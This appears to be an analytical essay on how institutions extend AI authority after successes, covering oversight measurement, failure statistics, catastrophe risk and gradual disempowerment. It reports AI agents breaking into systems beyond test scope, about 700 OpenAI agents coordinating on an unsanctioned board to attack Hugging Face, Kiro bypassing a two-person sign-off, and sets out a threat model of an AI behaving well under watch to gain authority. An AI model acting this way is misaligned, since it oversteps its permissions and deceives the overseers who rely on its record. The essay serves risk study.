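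User satisfaction is no substitute for evaluation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or make value-laden decisions for them. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations where this risk was moderate or severe.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a better record, in which AI companies note how serious each defect was and whether it was found during review, after review or only once the work was in use. More defects found after review would suggest weaker oversight, but they could also mean that the company had started looking harder for them.

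**Response to incidents.** In *Looks Fine to Me*, people caught 50% of hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that the extra caution after a failure can fade within minutes. Institutions can make it last by changing a rule, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Researchers should therefore measure how well people check in the week after an incident and again several months later. A long period without incidents may mean only that nobody is reporting them.

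**Definition of human control.** Changes to the definition are easy to confuse with changes to what the law allows. Britain's 2025 data law let firms automate more decisions, but the definition apparently stayed the same. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, the regulator, maintains that the law only clarified its existing view of what counts as involvement. It gives the example of a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated score, a decision that may still count as automated.

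Practice can also depart from a written definition. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the regulator spoke with 30 employers and concluded that many using automated recruitment were probably making fully automated decisions without realizing it.

**Reason for a new use.** Executives may cite AI's success in coding because it makes a good story, even if they based their decision on results from the new field. They may also leave it out of the official file even though it influenced them. The most useful evidence is a decision to go ahead despite weak or missing results from the new field. Goldman Sachs said that coding gave it confidence to try Claude in compliance work. That remark would be stronger evidence that acceptance carried over from coding if the bank had then skipped the supervised trial.

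### Separating habit from better AI

Any of these indicators could change over time without revealing the cause. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the user feedback they studied, but they could not tell whether the AI had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people were giving feedback. A trend in override rates would be similarly hard to explain.

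A better study would compare organizations that start using AI agents for the same new kind of work but have different amounts of earlier experience with them. Suppose 60 similar lenders want AI agents. Researchers randomly choose 30 to receive agents for coding and customer service now, while the other 30 wait. A year later, all 60 receive the same loan agent and the same report on how well it judges loans. Six months after that, half the lenders in each group receive a more accurate version, and the rest keep the old one.

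If habit matters, the experienced lenders should give the loan agent more freedom from the start. If capability matters, lenders that receive the better version should loosen their checks more than those that don't. Both could matter. Suppose experienced lenders let the agent decide 50% of loans without prior approval, the others allow 30%, and the better version adds 15 percentage points in both groups. Earlier experience would then account for 20 points and the improvement for 15.

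The researchers would also plant errors at every lender and have independent experts audit a sample of real loans, because the experienced lenders may have learned to supervise agents more efficiently. If those lenders review fewer loans, acceptance has transferred, but oversight has weakened only if they also miss more errors. The result is hard to predict, since *Looks Fine to Me* found no link between people's experience with AI agents and how many defects they caught.

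Experience also leaves a lender with software connections and trained staff, which make the next agent cheaper to add. To separate this effect from a change in attitudes, the researchers could give all 60 lenders the same connections and training. They should also follow the lenders for at least a year, because a gap that closes within weeks would mean habit affects only the first few decisions.

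The hardest part would be persuading 30 lenders to wait. A supplier with a long waiting list could make this easier by choosing at random which lenders get agents first. Otherwise, researchers would have to match lenders that adopted agents early with similar ones that didn't, using records of how cautious each was before it had agents. Those records would never capture every difference between the lenders.

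A study of sixty lenders could detect only a fairly large effect. If *d* is around 60% and typically varies by 15 points between lenders, planting 100 errors at each would measure the gap between the groups to within about 8 points. Planting 1,000 at each would barely narrow that margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between lenders. There aren't enough armies for a study like this, but an army could randomly assign office agents to some of its units and later plant false targets in their exercises.

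## Could this end in catastrophe?

Weaker oversight could cause many bad loans, wrong prescriptions and mistaken strikes without ending in catastrophe. The answer also depends on how catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 and defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organizations and governments took no new measures. They also rated finance and national security among the most vulnerable sectors.

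These estimates are opinions, not measured frequencies, and a $100 billion loss is far less severe than the loss of civilization. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from an earlier forecasting tournament of a roughly 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three irreversible outcomes: extinction, the collapse of civilization, and the loss of human influence over the future. It calls for separate evidence for each step toward any of them. Sequential normalization could at most supply an early step, by giving AI systems authority over money, medicine and weapons. Something would still have to go very wrong with that authority, and people would have to be unable to stop it or recover.

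### What a clean record proves

Suppose the furniture firm's agent has completed 10,000 coding tasks without a serious failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that rarely fails will often produce a clean record by luck. If it fails each task with probability *p*, and the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

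(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 tasks, it puts the failure rate below about 0.03%. It also gave the 1.2% limit for the first 250 patients in Utah's prescription pilot.

The limit applies only to tasks of the same kind that are independent of each other. If the 10,000 tasks came in batches of 50 nearly identical edits, the firm has effectively run about 200 tests, and the limit rises to 1.5%. The firm can't infer any limit for loans from this record, because the agent hasn't judged any.

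An AI's record can become useless even for one kind of task if conditions change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is roughly one case per 120 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to do anything similar.

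The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw a much higher rate when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organizations. The runs used one difficult challenge and left out the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards, so 21% isn't its rate in ordinary use. But an average taken mostly over safe conditions can be low even when the rate in dangerous conditions is high.

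The cost of a failure matters as much as its rate. If at most 0.03% of tasks fail, failures that cost $100 each would cost the firm at most 3 cents a task on average, but failures that cost $50 million each could cost it as much as $15,000 a task. For the worst failures, it may be impossible to collect a long enough failure-free record to be reassuring. British regulators wanted automatic landing to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. Proving this from the record alone would have taken about 30 million landings without a fatal accident, so the case for safety also had to rest on the system's design.

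A record can also look clean because nobody has found the failures. If the furniture firm's agent approved 10,000 loans last month, almost none will have gone bad yet, even if its judgment is poor. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the earliest of the four cases, which happened in January 2026 and came to light only in August. The company also went eleven months without noticing a gap in its screening for requests about known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report.

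### An agent that waits

The rule of three assumes that an agent's failures don't depend on what it could gain from them. An AI with hidden aims might break this assumption by behaving well while the stakes are low to gain more authority from people, then misusing it later.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the furniture firm's agent has hidden aims and a 99% chance that it is honest and competent. Both kinds of agent would handle refunds perfectly, so 10,000 refunds without an error leave the chance of hidden aims at 1%. The same record is strong evidence against ordinary unreliability, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 without a failure.

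Several conditions would have to hold for this to end in catastrophe:

- The AI has aims that conflict with its developers' and that persist from one task to the next.
- It can tell when it has little to gain, or when someone is testing it, and holds back.
- It hides this from the people and programs that monitor it.
- People give it more authority because of its good record.
- It becomes capable enough to do enormous harm, and the remaining safeguards fail to stop it.

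Sequential normalization is about the fourth condition. The others depend on how developers train and test AI, and on how well other safeguards work.

AI developers call an AI misaligned when it pursues aims they didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely in newer ones. That experience is another track record, and like the others it is weaker evidence if conditions change. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

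METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

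Limited capability is a temporary safeguard, and evaluators are finding it harder to show that models are still limited. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do, although it thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. In a November 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated R&D, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated AI research had been low in July, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

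This matters for any institution that gives an agent authority and then lets the supplier upgrade the model. The furniture firm might let an agent approve loans in 2026, when the agent isn't capable of a long deception. If the firm installs a much more capable model in 2027 without reviewing that permission, the new model has the same authority without the limitation that helped make the old one safe. The Pentagon's plan to adopt new models within 30 days of their release would create the same problem wherever it left existing permissions in place.

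### Many reasonable handovers

People might also lose control without any AI having hidden aims. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people lose much of their power to object. These losses can reinforce one another. For example, companies that make money from AI can lobby for laws that let them replace more workers.

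*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes a related scenario from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations gradually weaken society. Each harm is survivable, but together they leave society unable to withstand a shock it could once have absorbed.

Decisions that are individually reasonable can together remove the means of reversing them. Suppose ten lenders in a region each employ 20 loan officers, and each lender considers replacing them with an agent. If the agent works badly, the lender can hire from the 180 officers at the other nine, so the risk seems acceptable. But if all ten replace their officers in the same year, no competitor has any left to hire. A few years later, most of the people who could have trained new officers have retired, and the regulator struggles to find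 examiners who have judged loans themselves.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how institutions could permanently lose the ability to question an AI's decisions. They keep moving their experts from long-term work to the latest visible crisis, until too few people with the necessary expertise are left. Rebuilding that expertise would mean paying for slow human work while a faster system already seems to be doing the job. In Sahoo's simulation, people lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. Those figures come from the model's assumptions, not observed institutions, so they aren't useful as forecasts. The proposed remedy is more useful. It would reserve some important decisions for people even where AI is faster, because their judgment weakens without practice.

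Reasonable evidence supports the early part of this argument. Airline pilots who relied on automation kept their basic control skills but struggled with harder judgments, and staff cuts can make it expensive to abandon an agent that works badly. There is much weaker evidence that losses like these would spread across society and become permanent. Klarna, for instance, could still hire people when its AI assistant lowered the quality of its customer service.

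Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegating to AI doesn't by itself disempower people. They may still have the right to overrule the AI, a way to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. People would lose control permanently only if those options stopped working in practice.

A lender can check whether its staff could still do the work without its loan agent by switching the agent off for a day every three months and measuring how many applications they can judge, and how well. Suppose its officers handled 400 applications a day before the agent arrived and 350 in the first drill, but only 60 two years later. The lender could still legally take the decisions back from the agent, but its staff couldn't keep up with the applications. Regular drills would reveal the loss while there was still time to hire and train people.

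### Would people push back?

Jedlička objects that both scenarios treat people largely as onlookers. They describe how one loss of control leads to another, but leave out the reactions that could slow or reverse the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers were. People could mobilize even if they wrongly blamed AI for job losses.

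Resistance will also vary from place to place. The European Union has stronger labor protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, while China's government has tighter control over its companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and in different ways, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point when people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before that AI exists.

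The history of earlier technologies partly supports this. Pilots' unions opposed single-pilot flights, anesthesiologists campaigned against the Sedasys sedation machine, and San Francisco banned its agencies from using face recognition. But the textile workers' revolts didn't stop the power loom, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect.

The outcome depends most on whether people still have power by the time they object. An airline has to listen to its pilots because it can't fly without them, but loan officers can't put pressure on a lender by striking if it has already replaced them. Workers' resistance is therefore likely to be strongest early on, when the danger is still hard to see. Voters, customers and courts could still act later, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence of these groups would weaken too.

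Jedlička doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment. He thinks it could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order. His critique is a good reason to reject any forecast that treats disempowerment as inevitable, but it doesn't show how likely people are to prevent it. Some of the conflicts he imagines could themselves be disasters.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are skeptical for a different reason. They argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, software for predicting crime or child abuse still mostly uses decades-old statistical methods. There are good reasons to be slow. One tool hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in actual use. One of its inputs was whether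 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it could partly rely on doctors' own diagnoses.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this view in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change will depend more on people and organizations. They don't want to preserve every existing barrier, and cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case where caution holds back a safer technology. They argue for reforming institutions and making society resilient enough to withstand failures that better-designed AI doesn't prevent.

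Slow adoption gives institutions time to notice mistakes and keep their skills. It doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is also slow. Adoption may also speed up, because officials can remove some of the barriers. Utah exempted companies from its prescribing laws, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to eliminate "blockers", including testing requirements. Other barriers have held, such as the two-pilot rule in airliners. Sequential normalization is partly a claim that such barriers won't last, so their existence today can't settle whether it is right.

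### The July 2026 incident

A serious failure can show whether people push back. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

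The agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored. Their behavior shows that many agents can act together against their developer's wishes, but it doesn't look like a patient attempt to earn authority, because an agent with that plan would have had good reason to behave during the test.

The incident led to unusual outside scrutiny, with three independent researchers working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI and two outside research organizations published their findings on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR then called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported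 that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate and the attack was foreseeable.

AI testers became more cautious that summer. Anthropic disclosed the first three of its own incidents on July 30 and then searched far more widely for others. AISI, which reported its incident with Mythos 5 on August 4, no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

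Other fields showed no obvious slowdown. In August, Scalable Capital let AI assistants prepare customers' trades, and Anthropic made automated approval the default for many users of its coding agent. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and Utah announced three more medical pilots in October. Banking was more mixed, since regulators were increasing their scrutiny by October and the OCC issued its framework for agents in November.

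These dates are weak evidence that the incident made no difference. Institutions had probably prepared many of the decisions before July, and they might have moved faster without the incident. Some also used other companies' models, and nobody had died. A better test would look at decisions scheduled before the incident and compare those involving OpenAI's agents with similar ones involving other suppliers. If the incident mattered, institutions should have delayed, cancelled or added checks to more of the decisions involving OpenAI.

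It can be reasonable to keep using AI in one field after it fails in another. A lender that judges its loan agent only on loan results has some reason to give little weight to a failed cybersecurity test, though it should still check whether the same model could break into the lender's systems. But it should give equally little weight to the agent's success in coding. It would be worrying if people counted AI's successes in other fields but ignored its failures there. Researchers could look for this by checking whether the documents that justify new uses mention AI's achievements elsewhere but leave out its serious failures.

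### The case for expanding in stages

Expanding AI's use in stages may be the safest way to learn how to supervise it. If institutions kept agents out of all important work, they would avoid some failures now but get no practice in detecting errors and taking back control. If they later adopted agents in an emergency or under pressure from competitors, they could start with much more powerful systems and no experience. Delay can also harm people if a system is already better than the alternative.

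Small trials are a good way to find common flaws. Suppose the furniture firm's agent makes a serious mistake on one loan in 200, and each mistake costs $20,000. If officers carefully review its first 600 decisions before any money leaves, there is a 95% chance that the trial will include at least one such mistake. If the firm let the agent handle 20,000 loans unsupervised, it could expect about 100 mistakes, costing $2 million.

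Waymo's experience shows both the limits and the value of this approach. Years of freeway testing didn't reveal how badly its cars handled construction zones, but regulators could withdraw freeway access without stopping the whole service.

A trial is much worse at finding rare flaws. If the agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 loans, there is only a 0.6% chance that the mistake will appear in the first 600. A trial could also miss an agent that deliberately behaves well while people are watching, and that agent would gain more authority by passing. Staged expansion therefore needs safeguards that don't depend on the agent's good behavior, such as a limit on how much it can lend in a day. The agent must also be unable to change that limit. Amazon's Kiro, for example, got past a two-person sign-off by inheriting an engineer's access.

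Limits at each firm don't fully protect society if many firms rely on the same model. Suppose 5,000 lenders use it, each letting it lend up to $200,000 a day. If the same flaw made all their loans worthless, they could lose $1 billion a day and reach Saeri and colleagues' $100 billion threshold in 100 days. Borrowers can take years to default, so the lenders probably wouldn't find out in time unless someone independently checked the loans.
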